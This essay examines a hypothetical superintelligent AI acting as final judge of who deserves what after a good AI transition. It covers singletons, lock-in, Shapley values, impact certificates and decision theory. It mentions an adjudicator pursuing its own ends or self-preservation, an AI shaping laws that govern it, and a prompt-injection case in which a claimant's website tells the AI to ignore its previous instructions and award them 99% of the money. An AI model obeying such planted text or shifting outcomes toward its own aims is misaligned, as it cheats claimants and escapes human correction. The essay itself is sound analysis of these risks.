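# An AI that judges everyone: concentrated power, lock-in and the loss of human control over collective decisions

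## What it would mean for an AI to act as the world's adjudicator

An AI adjudicator is an AI system whose decisions about disputes, rights or rewards people treat as final. No such system exists on a world scale. The idea is part of speculation about what might follow superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human or human institution in nearly every field.

Suppose a company builds a superintelligence, nothing terrible happens, and the world quickly becomes very rich. People then have to divide the wealth. A researcher spent ten years on safety methods, one of which the company used. An official delayed an earlier, more dangerous launch by six months. A nurse had nothing to do with AI but kept a hospital running in the meantime. All three have some claim, and no human court could work out how much each contributed to the good outcome. So governments ask the superintelligence who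 deserves what. It produces a list of names and shares, and officials transfer the property accordingly.

In this scenario, the AI only answers a question. People make the answer final by acting on it and leaving themselves no way to revisit it.

The idea of judging contribution like this comes mostly from online forums where people interested in AI safety discuss the long-run future. Writers there have asked how humanity should divide its resources after superintelligence, and one reply is that people would by then have a far wiser adviser and should simply ask it. One possible rule they discuss is retroactive reward, which means paying people afterwards for good they turn out to have done. A project called Impact Markets tried to set up a version in which humans, rather than a superintelligence, would do the judging. In a forum thread on *retroactive funding for alignment*, one of the people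 behind the project recalls a plan under which funders could pay out if humanity had survived another year, or had survived the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people at most work). The team tried for about two years but could find no more funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

### Superintelligence, singletons and lock-in

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021). He defines it as any intellect that far outperforms humans at thinking in virtually every domain of interest. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) adds that superintelligence is expected to bring revolutionary technological and economic advances on timescales much shorter than people are used to. In *Superintelligence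 and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses a less strict definition that covers AI agents that can generally outperform humans at cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities.

An AI judge's abilities should be compared with those of institutions more than with those of individuals. Courts, parliaments and audit offices would have to supervise it, and they pool the abilities of many people. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) accordingly considers a system whose abilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution across a broad range of the matters governments deal with.

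A verdict that is final everywhere also needs a power behind it that nobody can defy. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. His examples of those features, taxation and the allocation of territory, are close to what a judge of rewards would decide. A singleton need not be an AI, since a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would also count. If the superintelligence submits its list of shares to a world republic that can reject the list, the republic is the singleton and the AI works for it. If nobody can reject the list, the AI is much closer to being the singleton itself.

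Bostrom sees advantages in a good singleton. It could end arms races and, if it existed early enough, stop a state or clique from using a technological lead to take enormous resources. His main concern is that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. Today, a badly run state loses people to emigration and falls behind its competitors. Other states may intervene, and its citizens can look abroad for a model of reform. These checks would disappear under a singleton because no state would be outside its control. He also thinks that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton perpetually stable. That would be an instance of lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the future is very unlikely to change. Whether lock-in is technically feasible is a separate question.

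### The four powers of an adjudicator

Deciding who deserves what takes four powers. Someone has to find out what the researcher, the official and the nurse did, and what would have happened if they hadn't. Someone has to choose the rule, such as equal shares for all or shares in proportion to the good each person did. Someone has to apply the rule to the facts and calculate a figure for each claimant. And someone has to enforce the result, including against people who refuse to hand anything over. Most countries divide these powers among investigators and juries, legislatures, judges, and police or bailiffs.

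An AI adjudicator that only finds facts is the least alarming version. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) reports that researchers have already looked at delegating bail, child protection, tenancy and credit decisions to AI. Algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive human judges in bail cases, but the record is mixed. According to research that Rost cites, COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, did no better than untrained volunteers with minimal information. Researchers could establish this by comparing the predictions with whether defendants reoffended. Nobody could run the same comparison on a claim about how the world would have gone without the official's six-month delay, so whoever rules on such claims has a good deal of unchecked power. Even if a legislature alone chose the rules, the AI's findings of fact could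 settle most of the outcome.

An AI that also has the power to apply the rule is a judge in the ordinary sense. If it decides badly, a legislature can still amend the rule, or an official can decline to enforce it.

Choosing the rule is a larger step, because the AI may have a stake in it. Kolt points out that an AI with influence over the laws that apply to it has the opportunity to write its own law. His example is an AI that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations to remove obstacles to its own online transactions or those of other AIs. The constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide the behaviour of its Claude models is a mild precedent. Kolt notes that its authors include several Claude models as well as five employees. The models contributed at the company's invitation, not by scheming. A conflict of interest would be hard to avoid with rewards, because a superintelligence that chose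 the rule for crediting contributions to a good future would itself be a contributor, as would the company that built it.

Enforcement does the most to prevent decisions from being reconsidered. Human authorities detect only some breaches of the law, but Kolt thinks AI agents could for the first time make "perfect enforcement" possible by discovering and penalising even the most minor infraction. He expects this to change people's relationship with law, probably for the worse. Civil disobedience would no longer be possible in practice, and someone with a lawful challenge to a rule might be penalised before a court heard their argument. A claimant who thinks the list of shares is unjust relies on enforcement being imperfect if she stays in her house while she contests it.

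If one AI system holds all four powers, it can get the facts wrong and transfer someone's property as a result, with no person in a position to question the mistake. Splitting the powers among four AI systems might help less than it seems. Kolt expects the agents that produce law to run on a handful of underlying models, so an AI that drafts a statute and an AI that decides cases under it could have the same values and blind spots. Their errors would then be correlated, even though they were formally separate branches of government.

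### Advising, holding a mandate and ruling

These powers are also more dangerous when people cannot refuse the AI's judgments. An adviser leaves the decision with someone else. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the risk-assessment program COMPAS in sentencing but required warnings about its opacity and limitations. Rost reads the ruling as letting the program inform a sentence without determining it. The judges did not know how the program reached its scores, because the developer had claimed trade secret protection, but they could still form their own view of the defendant.

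At that point, Rost leaves open whether the line between advising and deciding would hold if the adviser were vastly more capable than the judge. Legal wording alone probably wouldn't preserve it. A judge who overrules an adviser that is nearly always right will want a reason she can defend, and she may not have one. Rost takes up the philosopher David Estlund's answer that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to command. On that view the judge is entitled to disagree, but she still has no help in working out when she should.

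Between advice and rule there is room for a limited and revocable mandate, and Rost specifies one in five conditions:

- An AI well beyond any human institution in ability occupies a defined role within a system of government that has several levels.
- A constitution confines it to a stated domain, such as checking compliance with treaties or monitoring threats to human survival.
- National, regional and local bodies keep full authority over everything they have not explicitly delegated.
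- Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
- They must also reauthorise it periodically.

These conditions deliberately exclude world government. Rost sets them out to test the idea and does not propose that anyone build such a thing. A mandate of this kind for dividing wealth might let the AI settle claims on one fund for five years, with an appeal to a human court.

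The Roman dictatorship was a human mandate with similar limits. In an extreme emergency the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority, for no more than six months and only to preserve the existing constitutional order. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, resolved the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes the institution's success to its setting, in which a dictator was not far more capable than everyone else, his community expected him to step down, and he would have suffered politically for staying. It isn't obvious what would constrain an AI in the same way.

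An AI rules when nobody can refuse its decisions or end its role. Bostrom uses "sovereign AI" differently, to mean an AI that acts on its own in the world in pursuit of broad, long-range goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to his book, compares the sovereign with two other types: the oracle, which only answers questions, and the genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. The types differ in how much ongoing say people have in what the AI does, but an AI's type doesn't determine how much power it has over anyone. According to the guide, an AI with an office job and no plans to take over the world would also be a sovereign. The superintelligence that drew up the list of shares was an oracle, but it still ruled, because people had bound themselves to its answer.

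### Three separate worries

People who object to an AI adjudicator may fear different things, and evidence that settles one fear may not address the others.

One fear is that the AI would pursue its own ends. An AI is aligned if its goals and conduct match what its designers or users intend, and an AI judge might not be. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* sets out Bostrom's case for taking this seriously. He starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a highly intelligent judge could still be unfair. He adds the instrumental convergence thesis, a prediction that advanced AI would seek self-preservation, self-improvement and resources in pursuit of its goals, even to the disadvantage of humans. A misaligned adjudicator could issue verdicts that each look reasonable but together gradually shift property towards whatever serves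 its own purposes.

Alignment would remove that danger, but an AI that does exactly what its users intend is only as fair as they are, and there may be very few of them. *Superintelligence 15* notes that even an oracle that works as intended can be misused. Bostrom describes a larger version of this problem, in which a state, an elite group or an individual gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or appropriate enormous resources. The first project to build a superintelligence might gain such an advantage. Its owners could then misuse an adjudicator simply by choosing the rule it applies, even if it got the facts and arithmetic right.

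Now suppose that the AI is aligned, that it serves everyone, and that its shares are the right ones. People would still have no say. Rost draws here on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of any agent's capacity for arbitrary interference, whether or not the agent ever uses it. By that standard even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates the people it governs, unless they can effectively contest what it does. Rost assumes an AI that at least tries to fulfil its mandate and tests the arrangement against six requirements:

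- legitimacy
- accountability
- corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction, replacement or shutdown
- non-domination
- subsidiarity, the principle of deciding matters at the lowest level that can handle them
- resilience

Four of the six show structural failures despite the favourable assumption, and better institutional design looks able to repair only two of those.

This complaint doesn't depend on superintelligence. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies it to private firms that set norms for speech at massive scale and to agencies that automate their decisions. The paper describes the result as "governance by no one" when people get no reasons they can follow, no identifiable author and no meaningful reconsideration. Readers who judge governments purely by results may not worry much about this. Bostrom and colleagues, who try to stay neutral between such views, list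 allocation and process separately among the things that policy on superintelligence should get right. An adjudicator could divide the wealth well and still do badly on process.

Addressing one fear can make another worse. Making an AI more obedient is a natural way to keep it from pursuing its own goals, but it gives more power to whoever gives it orders. An AI that refuses its owners' worst commands protects everyone else, but it is also deciding for itself which humans to obey. If people keep the right to reject its verdicts, some will use that right just because they want a larger share for themselves.

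## How a superintelligence could decide who contributed

A superintelligence that knew more about the past than any human court could better measure what each person contributed, though the extra knowledge would help less than one might expect. That knowledge would hardly help it choose a rule for dividing the wealth.

### Four rules for dividing the wealth

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has compared four ways of dividing resources after a good transition to superintelligence, one in which people survive and the AI is aligned:

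- in proportion to what people already control, including AI systems
- equally among everyone then alive
- in whatever way the AI judges will do the most good, with no preference for existing people
- in proportion to the good that people did beforehand, as assessed afterwards

If nobody changes the law, resources will be divided roughly according to who controls them now, because the profits of AI systems flow to their owners. Hubinger thinks this would be a moral catastrophe if the owners did nothing good with the resources, and he wouldn't call an AI that brought it about aligned. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that the proportions might also never change. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get ahead by working, and everyone earns about the same return on investments because their AI advice is about equally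 good. A shareholder with a thousand times the nurse's savings would still have a thousand times as much after the economy had grown a millionfold.

Lermen (2026), in *On owning galaxies*, doubts that property will last that long. He describes property rights as entries in government databases that depend on somebody's power to uphold them. He sees no reason why an AI acting in humanity's interests would preserve whatever distribution existed when it arrived, and he warns people who are speeding up AI that they could end up with nothing. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that companies train their models to follow a written specification, not to pursue the moral good in this sense. The specification is likely to include serving users well and not breaking national law. If that kind of alignment holds, the new economy could grow out of the old one and money could stay valuable.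 Present control would then determine who owns what without anyone choosing it as a rule, because the AI would be obedient and the laws unchanged.

Hubinger expects a moral catastrophe under equal shares too, although they sound fairer, because only people alive at the time would get a share, and they would be oligarchs over everyone born later. One reader defended equal shares, arguing that a utilitarian who wants to provide for future people can use her own share but has no claim on anyone else's. Another reader answered that people who didn't know whether they would be born early or late would never agree to give everything to the early ones. The first reader declined to reason from that position, because early and late people might differ too much for it to bind him. He added that if there is a sound argument for giving future people more, a superintelligence acting on his behalf would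 find it.

Equal shares might not stay equal, either. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, people hold tradable claims on resources in space. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) objects that people who were rich before superintelligence would buy the galaxies. Something similar happened after the Soviet Union collapsed, when ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people had control. The essay suggests banning the sale of such claims, or leaving most of the resources unallocated so that later generations can correct mistakes.

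Hubinger comes closest to endorsing the rule that puts resources wherever they would do the most good. It resembles coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. His reservations are that people alive now might refuse a rule that gives them no preference, and that it gives nobody a reason to behave well beforehand. One of his readers had the more basic worry that an AI with no preference for existing people might find that the resources keeping them alive could support happier beings, and that gently converting people into something better would take more resources than recycling them.

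Hubinger thinks rewarding people for past good would create the best incentives of the four rules. But people who did a lot of good before the transition may not keep doing good afterwards, and the safety researcher could waste her fortune. Hubinger would probably combine this rule with the one that puts resources to their best use. He would consider an outcome based on past good alone a failure, and likewise one based on present control or equal shares. Ultimately, he would ask the aligned AI, and he expects its answer to be better than all four.

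Someone who worked on the AI Futures Project's scenario makes a similar argument in a forum exchange on *AI 2040 Plan A*. He writes that using AIs to solve such problems is basically the right move, but that making them philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Engineers can test whether an AI predicts the weather or proves theorems, but they have no set of correct answers for testing whether it divides things fairly.

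### Shares that don't depend on contribution

Bostrom and colleagues instead ask how the unusual circumstances of superintelligence should change people's views on distribution, whatever those views are now. They arrive at three criteria, none of which requires anyone to measure contributions.

Their criterion of universal benefit is based on who bears the risk. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still share the risk of building a superintelligence. If it goes well, fairness requires that she get some of the gains, because she bore some of the risk without being asked. The nurse in the earlier example has the same claim, whether or not keeping the hospital open made the transition any safer.

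The second criterion is epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. It requires that values get the resources they need if they need only a tiny fraction of the total and almost nobody opposes them for any reason other than the resources they use. For 5% of world output to be enough to pay everyone alive $40,000 a year, output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. In a world that rich, it would matter enormously that the owners gave something away, but it might hardly matter whether they gave 1% or 10%.

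The remaining criterion is continuity. Bostrom and colleagues want to avoid unnecessarily large concentration, in which wealth and power become more unequal, and unnecessarily large permutation, in which people's future rank depends less on their present one. This is partly because nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence or where. Most people would rather be sure of a decent share than gamble on a vast one, so an agreement to share the gains works like insurance. Most people would likewise prefer certain power over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

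A rule that pays people only for the good they have done would do badly on these criteria. It could give almost everything to a few thousand people in AI safety, which would be both a concentration and a permutation, and it could leave the girl in Azerbaijan with nothing. The two approaches are easier to combine if everyone gets a generous minimum and the adjudicator divides only part of the rest according to contribution. If it then misjudged the researcher's contribution, she would lose a bonus but not her livelihood. *AI 2040*'s epilogue suggests something like this, with a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically.

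### Whether anyone would pay for past good

Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, asked what a responsible person should do instead of saving for retirement if property rights might not survive the arrival of AGI. One possibility was to make the good they had done visible to future people and AIs.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he wouldn't worry much about visibility. He expects a superintelligent humanity to be very good at working out what people did and whether it helped, and he thinks many survivors will want to reward those who got them through the transition. If the transition goes well, he sees about a 70% chance that future civilisations will spend a decent amount of resources on rewarding past conduct, though he didn't claim great confidence in that number.

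Habryka said he would probably use part of his own share for ancestor simulations, computer re-creations of people who lived in the past. Another participant worried that a re-creation detailed enough to be useful might be conscious and might suffer. Habryka thought some suffering was acceptable for the sake of the long-term future, though he wasn't certain, and he expected there would be other ways to find out who was responsible for what. The objection is serious for a thorough adjudicator. To find out what the official's six-month delay achieved, it might have to create a great many people and put them through the version of history without the delay.

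Kwa was pessimistic about the rewards. He posted a list of historical cases that the AI model Claude had compiled. Darwin and Curie got statues and prizes in their names, but their descendants receive no continuing payment. Abolitionists and suffragettes got late and mostly symbolic recognition. Holocaust survivors and interned Japanese Americans received money, but as victims of injustice and only after long political struggles. Someone else pointed out that societies have often given victorious commanders land and titles. Habryka argued that prizes and workplaces routinely reward good work after the event. A sceptic replied that he knew of no employer who rewards people after they have left.

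This history is weaker evidence than it looks. Every society on the list was poor compared with a civilisation that has the resources of whole galaxies, and most had urgent uses for the money. Such a civilisation could reward its benefactors with a tiny share of its wealth. But disputes over who deserves what are also listed as a cause, and great wealth wouldn't end those.

Kwa said he would feel better if an AI company, a state or anyone else with substantial control over the future had ever mentioned a rate of payment. He proposed a minimum of one hundred-millionth of all reachable resources for each "microdoom" averted, meaning each one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of doom. Going from certain doom to perfect safety would avert a million microdooms, so the most anyone would have to pay out at that rate is 1,000,000 × 0.00000001, or 1% of all reachable resources.

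That ceiling depends on how the adjudicator assigns credit. Suppose three people were each indispensable to a project that cut the chance of doom by 50 percentage points. Each can truthfully say that the whole reduction would have been lost without her. If the adjudicator credited each of them with all 500,000 microdooms, worth half a percent of everything, together they would collect 1.5%.

### Why the facts don't settle who gets credit

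The three claimants are using counterfactual contribution, the value that would have been lost if one person had not acted. This is the natural way to think about making a difference, but *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) collects cases where it gives strange results. For example, Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so each man's counterfactual contribution is zero and neither gets any credit for it.

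Sempere prefers the Shapley value, which is what a person adds to a joint result, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. A safety project worth 12 units of good needs A, who had the idea, and one engineer, either B or C.

Counterfactual contribution measures how much the group's value drops when one person is removed. Without A, the value drops from 12 to 0, so A gets 12. Without B, C can still do the engineering, so the value stays at 12 and B gets 0. C also gets 0, because B can do the engineering without C.

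For the Shapley value, imagine the three arriving one at a time and credit each with whatever their arrival adds. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **8** | **2** | **2** |

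A completes the project in four of the six orders, so A gets 4 × 12 ÷ 6 = 8. B completes it only in the order A, B, C, so B gets 12 ÷ 6 = 2. C also gets 2, because C completes it only in the order A, C, B.

An adjudicator with a perfect record of the project would know everything in that table and still have to choose between the two answers. Sempere argues for the Shapley value because it is the only measure with all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total, so the three claimants in Kwa's scheme couldn't collect 1.5%. Interchangeable people get equal shares. A person's credit for two separate projects is the sum of their credit for each. Someone whose presence never makes a difference gets nothing.

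These properties are attractive, but they don't capture everything people mean by deserving something. Suppose B did all the engineering while C, who could have done it, took the year off. The Shapley value still gives them 2 each, because it depends on what C could have done. Counterfactual contribution also gives them equal credit, at zero each. Most people would want B to get more. The adjudicator could exclude C for not having taken part, but then A and B become equally indispensable and the Shapley value gives them 6 each. A's credit is therefore 12 by counterfactual contribution, 8 by the Shapley value with C included, or 6 with C excluded, and no further investigation could settle which of these the adjudicator should use.

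The superintelligence also has to decide what counts as one contributor. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If the government is a single contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government is ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, even though the people and the work are the same. In the safety project, suppose A is really two people whose work was equally essential. They now get 5 each and the engineers get 1 each, so counting A as two people raises the total for the side with the idea from 8 to 10. An AI company would likewise benefit from registering every employee as a separate contributor.

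Timing causes a similar problem. If the adjudicator takes the clinics as given, the charity that sent the reminders gets the credit for all the extra vaccinations. If the clinics came later and the adjudicator takes the charity's readiness as given, the government gets the credit. The Shapley value ignores the order in which things happened, which stops latecomers from claiming everything, but it can be a poor guide to deciding what to do. A donor who knows that another donor has already paid half the cost of a project should usually treat that money as settled and ask what her own would add, though that doesn't mean she deserves all the credit if the project succeeds.

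Another difficulty is that the number of groups the adjudicator must value doubles with each extra contributor. Three contributors form eight possible groups, counting the empty one, and thirty form more than a billion. Statisticians get round this by sampling, and a superintelligence could sample far more than they can. For the transition to superintelligence, though, each group's value is a claim about how history would have gone if only those people had taken part. Habryka may be right that a superintelligence could find out what everyone did, but working out how billions of histories that never happened would have gone is much harder.

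### Impact certificates

Some people have tried to leave such judgments to a market. Someone who does a good deed can issue and sell an impact certificate, which is a claim to the credit for that deed. Buyers treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed, so they should pay as much for it as they would have paid to make the deed happen.

Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares the arrangement to venture capital for charity. In its example, someone needs $1 million for a plan to end malaria in Senegal. Investors who think the plan will work buy shares in its impact. If it works, they sell the shares at a profit to foundations or wealthy altruists. The post calls these buyers "final oracular funders". In the AI adjudicator scenario, the superintelligence would take their place.

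If the researcher, her colleagues and their donors issued a certificate, they would have to bargain over how to split it, much as business partners split profits, but nobody would need to compute a Shapley value. The certificate's price would depend on what individual buyers valued. An AI whose verdict was final would replace these separate judgments with a single one.

One argument for paying afterwards is that it saves effort, because results are easier to see than prospects. If only one in ten projects succeeds, a funder who waits has a tenth as many to examine, and the investors do the rest of the sifting with their own money. Actual sales have been few and don't always fit the theory. In 2021 the charity Noora Health, which trains mothers of newborns in South Asia, auctioned a digital token that worked somewhat like a certificate. The investor Paul Graham bought it for cryptocurrency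 then worth about $5.2 million, but he was paying for good that the charity had yet to do.

### Luck, harm and hindsight

A certificate's price can't fall below zero. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that this is a severe flaw. The certificate of a project that did terrible harm sells for zero, the same as that of a project that did nothing. Investors gain if a dangerous project turns out well and lose no more than their stake if it turns out badly, so they may pay a high price for a project that everyone, including them, expects to do more harm than good.

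Suppose a project has an even chance of saving one life or killing two people. On average, it causes a net loss of half a life, so nobody should start it. If it happens to go well, an assessor who looks only at results will pay for the life saved. Some designers of impact markets have proposed that funders should instead use the lower of the project's actual value and the value a reasonable person would have expected beforehand, in which case this project would earn nothing even if it went well.

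Ofer and Cotton-Barratt don't think the rule would work in a market, because many buyers would simply pay for results they liked, and one careless rich buyer is enough to set the price. A single adjudicator wouldn't have that problem. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also expect hindsight bias, where assessors who know that a gamble succeeded overestimate how good a bet it was. A superintelligence might be less prone to this than people are, but it would need to reconstruct what people could have known at the time, and the evidence may be inconclusive. For example, people in AI safety still disagree about whether founding OpenAI or Anthropic was a good idea given the information available then.

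An adjudicator appointed after superintelligence is especially at risk of hindsight bias, because it can exist only if things went well. Suppose a developer can either launch her own system, with a 10% chance of saving the world and a 90% chance of destroying it, or stand aside for a more careful group with a 15% chance of saving it. If she launches and fails, there will be no adjudicator and nobody left to blame her. If she succeeds, an adjudicator that judges by results will credit her with saving everyone, even though, given what she knew, her choice cut humanity's chance of survival by a third.

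Judging people by what was known at the time is kinder to those who chose well and were unlucky. The safety researcher worked for ten years, and the company used only one of her methods. If the others were equally promising when she developed them, it seems harsh to pay her for only that one. Similarly, the official may have been right to delay a launch by six months even if engineers later discover that the earlier system would have been harmless. In that case, his delay did no good and held up whatever cures the system would have found.

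But the adjudicator can't just accept people's own estimates, because the most overconfident would then get the most credit. One of Hubinger's readers proposed a scheme based on probabilities instead. Everyone starts with a full share and loses some of it for endangering others, so someone whose actions lead to doom in two-thirds of possible futures keeps a third. Nobody's share falls below zero. Another reader spotted a problem. When the developer gives her system a 10% chance of working, she means that she doesn't know whether the design is sound, not that it works in a tenth of possible futures. If the design is sound, it would have worked in nearly all of them, and the scheme would let her keep almost her full share. She was reckless because she acted knowing so little, so the adjudicator would have to work out what she was justified in believing on the evidence she had.

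Dividing blame for a harm that several people caused raises the same question as dividing credit. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, when one release is enough to do all the damage. The damage would have happened without any one of them, so by counterfactual contribution none of them did any harm. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage. That seems clearly better here, and this is probably the strongest of Sempere's examples.

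Penalising people for harm takes more power than rewarding them for doing good. The designers of Hypercerts, a system for issuing impact certificates, advise against paying in retrospect where significant harm is possible, because a private scheme open to anyone can't impose penalties afterwards. Readers of Ofer and Cotton-Barratt suggested that project founders could put up money that a funder may destroy if the project does harm, or be required to buy insurance covering the whole cost of any damage as assessed later. These measures might restrain a careless charity, but they would do little about a project that could end in human extinction, because nobody would be left to enforce them. An adjudicator with powers of enforcement could fine people directly, but this would fix one of the market's worst faults by giving the adjudicator more power over everyone it judges.

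### Claimants who game the assessor

People with a fortune at stake will try to influence the verdict. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* predicts that any scheme for rewarding altruists will be unusually easy to game, because people will pursue whatever the scheme measures instead of doing good. A claimant could exaggerate her part in the records or, without lying, persuade the adjudicator to count her team as twenty contributors instead of one.

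Current AI systems can be manipulated by much cruder methods. A software developer posted on a forum about an app he is writing that would divide money among people according to an AI's judgement of their scientific and free-software achievements. He realised that someone could write on their own website that the AI should ignore its previous instructions and award them 99% of the money. This is called prompt injection. Developers train models to resist it, but the training doesn't always work. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of working, a claimant who tries ten thousand times has a better than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once.

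The developer had hoped to fix this with appeals to another AI judge. But an appeal judge that reads the same website can be misled by the same sentence, especially if it is a similar model trained on much the same text. ChatGPT advised him to show the appeal judge only a summary of the case. That would keep out the planted sentence, but if the misled AI wrote the summary, the appeal judge could not detect the error. He concluded that people would have to do the judging.

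## How an expected verdict could change behaviour before the AI exists

People who expect a verdict from a future AI adjudicator can change their behaviour before the AI exists, even though the verdict itself will come too late to affect what they did. A safety researcher, for example, might work harder because she hopes for a reward. For that to happen, she has to expect that an adjudicator will exist, believe that it will reward her, and be able to do the things it would reward.

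Some people already have a vague expectation of this kind. Higgypop's *Should we be polite to artificial intelligence?* reports a Talker Research poll of 2,000 people in which 39% thought that past behaviour towards AI would one day count for something. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people, about 12% of whom were polite to AI because they feared future consequences. Saying please takes little effort, so these answers don't show whether anyone would change careers because of such an expectation.

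Religion offers more evidence, because believers have long expected a verdict on their lives. *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* describes research in which students who believed in an angry, punishing God tended to cheat least on an academic task, while those who believed in a comforting, forgiving God cheated more. These are correlations, and students inclined to cheat may prefer a forgiving God. Societies that believe in gods who punish wrongdoing also tend to be larger, but *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that the databases behind this finding have gaps and unrepresentative samples.

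Someone who fully believes in the reward may still lack the money to act on that belief. According to Astral Codex Ten, a simple promise to pay for good deeds later will at best get a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway, because it doesn't fund the work up front. A researcher might need ten years of salary before any superintelligence could reward her. Kwa offered to sell Habryka shares in any prizes Kwa might later receive, if Habryka thought they would be worth at least 1% of the value of Kwa's work. Kwa doubted the sale would happen, because people in AI safety have such urgent uses for their money today.

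People also have to guess which rule the adjudicator will use. Hubinger asked early on how resources should be divided because these guesses affect what people do now. If people expect shares to depend on who has control at present, they have a reason to gain control of AI systems instead of making them safe. If they expect equal shares, they might try to spread their ideals or raise many children who share them, though one reader thought there was too little time left for that to matter. An AI with no preference for existing people would give selfish people a reason to stop anyone from building it. Hubinger therefore wants people to expect a reward for the good they have done.

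### Whether a later AI would have any reason to pay

Suppose a superintelligence arrives, everything goes well, and nobody has promised the researcher anything. Paying her would use up resources and couldn't change how hard she had already worked. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, an agent should choose the act that will have the best effects, so the AI should keep the money unless paying her would do some good later. If the researcher foresees this, she expects nothing and the incentive disappears.

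Critics of causal decision theory often begin with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get $30 each if both cooperate and $10 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $50. Whatever the other player does, refusing to cooperate pays more. But suppose the other player is an exact copy who reasons in the same way. Both will make the same choice, so each gets $30 by cooperating or $10 by refusing. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defends one of several theories that recommend cooperating here. On these theories, an agent should ask what would happen if its whole way of making decisions led to each choice, including the effects on anyone who had predicted that choice.

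An adjudicator that reasoned like this might pay the researcher. If she can predict what it will do, its disposition to pay gave her a reason to work. Suppose paying her costs the AI 1 unit and her extra work is worth 100. A policy of paying is then worthwhile if it makes her more than one percentage point more likely to do the work. For a civilisation that owns galaxies, the payment would be tiny compared with the benefit, so even a very weak link between its policy and her behaviour could make paying worthwhile.

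The forum dispute is largely about whether an AI's later verdict can give people any incentive now. Habryka is very confident that much smarter people won't accept a theory that rules out such incentives, just as he wouldn't expect them to reject evolution. He is less sure that the incentives affect people alive today. A critic replied that intelligence doesn't guarantee good philosophy, and that nobody can yet work out the mathematics of a human trying to predict a superintelligence. The critic added that the correct theory might imply that later rewards give people today practically no incentive. Habryka agreed that this was possible but thought it unlikely.

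They also disagreed about what everyday life shows. Habryka argued that most people feel they shouldn't betray a partner even in the last round of a game. If partners did betray each other in the last round, they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Kwa thought people have this norm because being trustworthy is useful. An employer who breaks a promise loses its reputation, so rewarding an employee is never truly a one-time act. He thought the comparison would be fair if the US government had already announced that it would award galaxies for good work.

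An all-powerful adjudicator may have even less reason to reward people for what they did before it existed. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, a forum post about cooperation between agents that can't affect each other, suggests that an agent with no equals probably has no interest in such cooperation. It might be more cooperative if it were unsure whether it had equals. But the more secure the AI's rule, the less it needs a reputation for giving rewards.

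People could avoid much of this dispute by making promises now. A government could pass a law to reward the people who helped, or a company could design its AI to do so. The AI would pay because paying was one of its goals, and the researcher wouldn't need an unusual theory of rationality to expect the money. She would still need to believe that whoever made the promise would have enough control over the future to keep it.

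### When the reward makes catastrophe likelier

A credible reward can still encourage the wrong choice. One of Hubinger's readers illustrated this with the developer described earlier. She can launch her own system, which has a 10% chance of saving the world, or stand aside for a group with a 15% chance, and in either case everyone dies if the attempt fails.

Let every survivor receive a share worth *b*, and let the rescuer receive an extra reward worth *R*. Nobody gets anything if the world ends. For a selfish developer, the two options are worth:

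- A: 0.10 × (*b* + *R*)
- B: 0.15 × *b*

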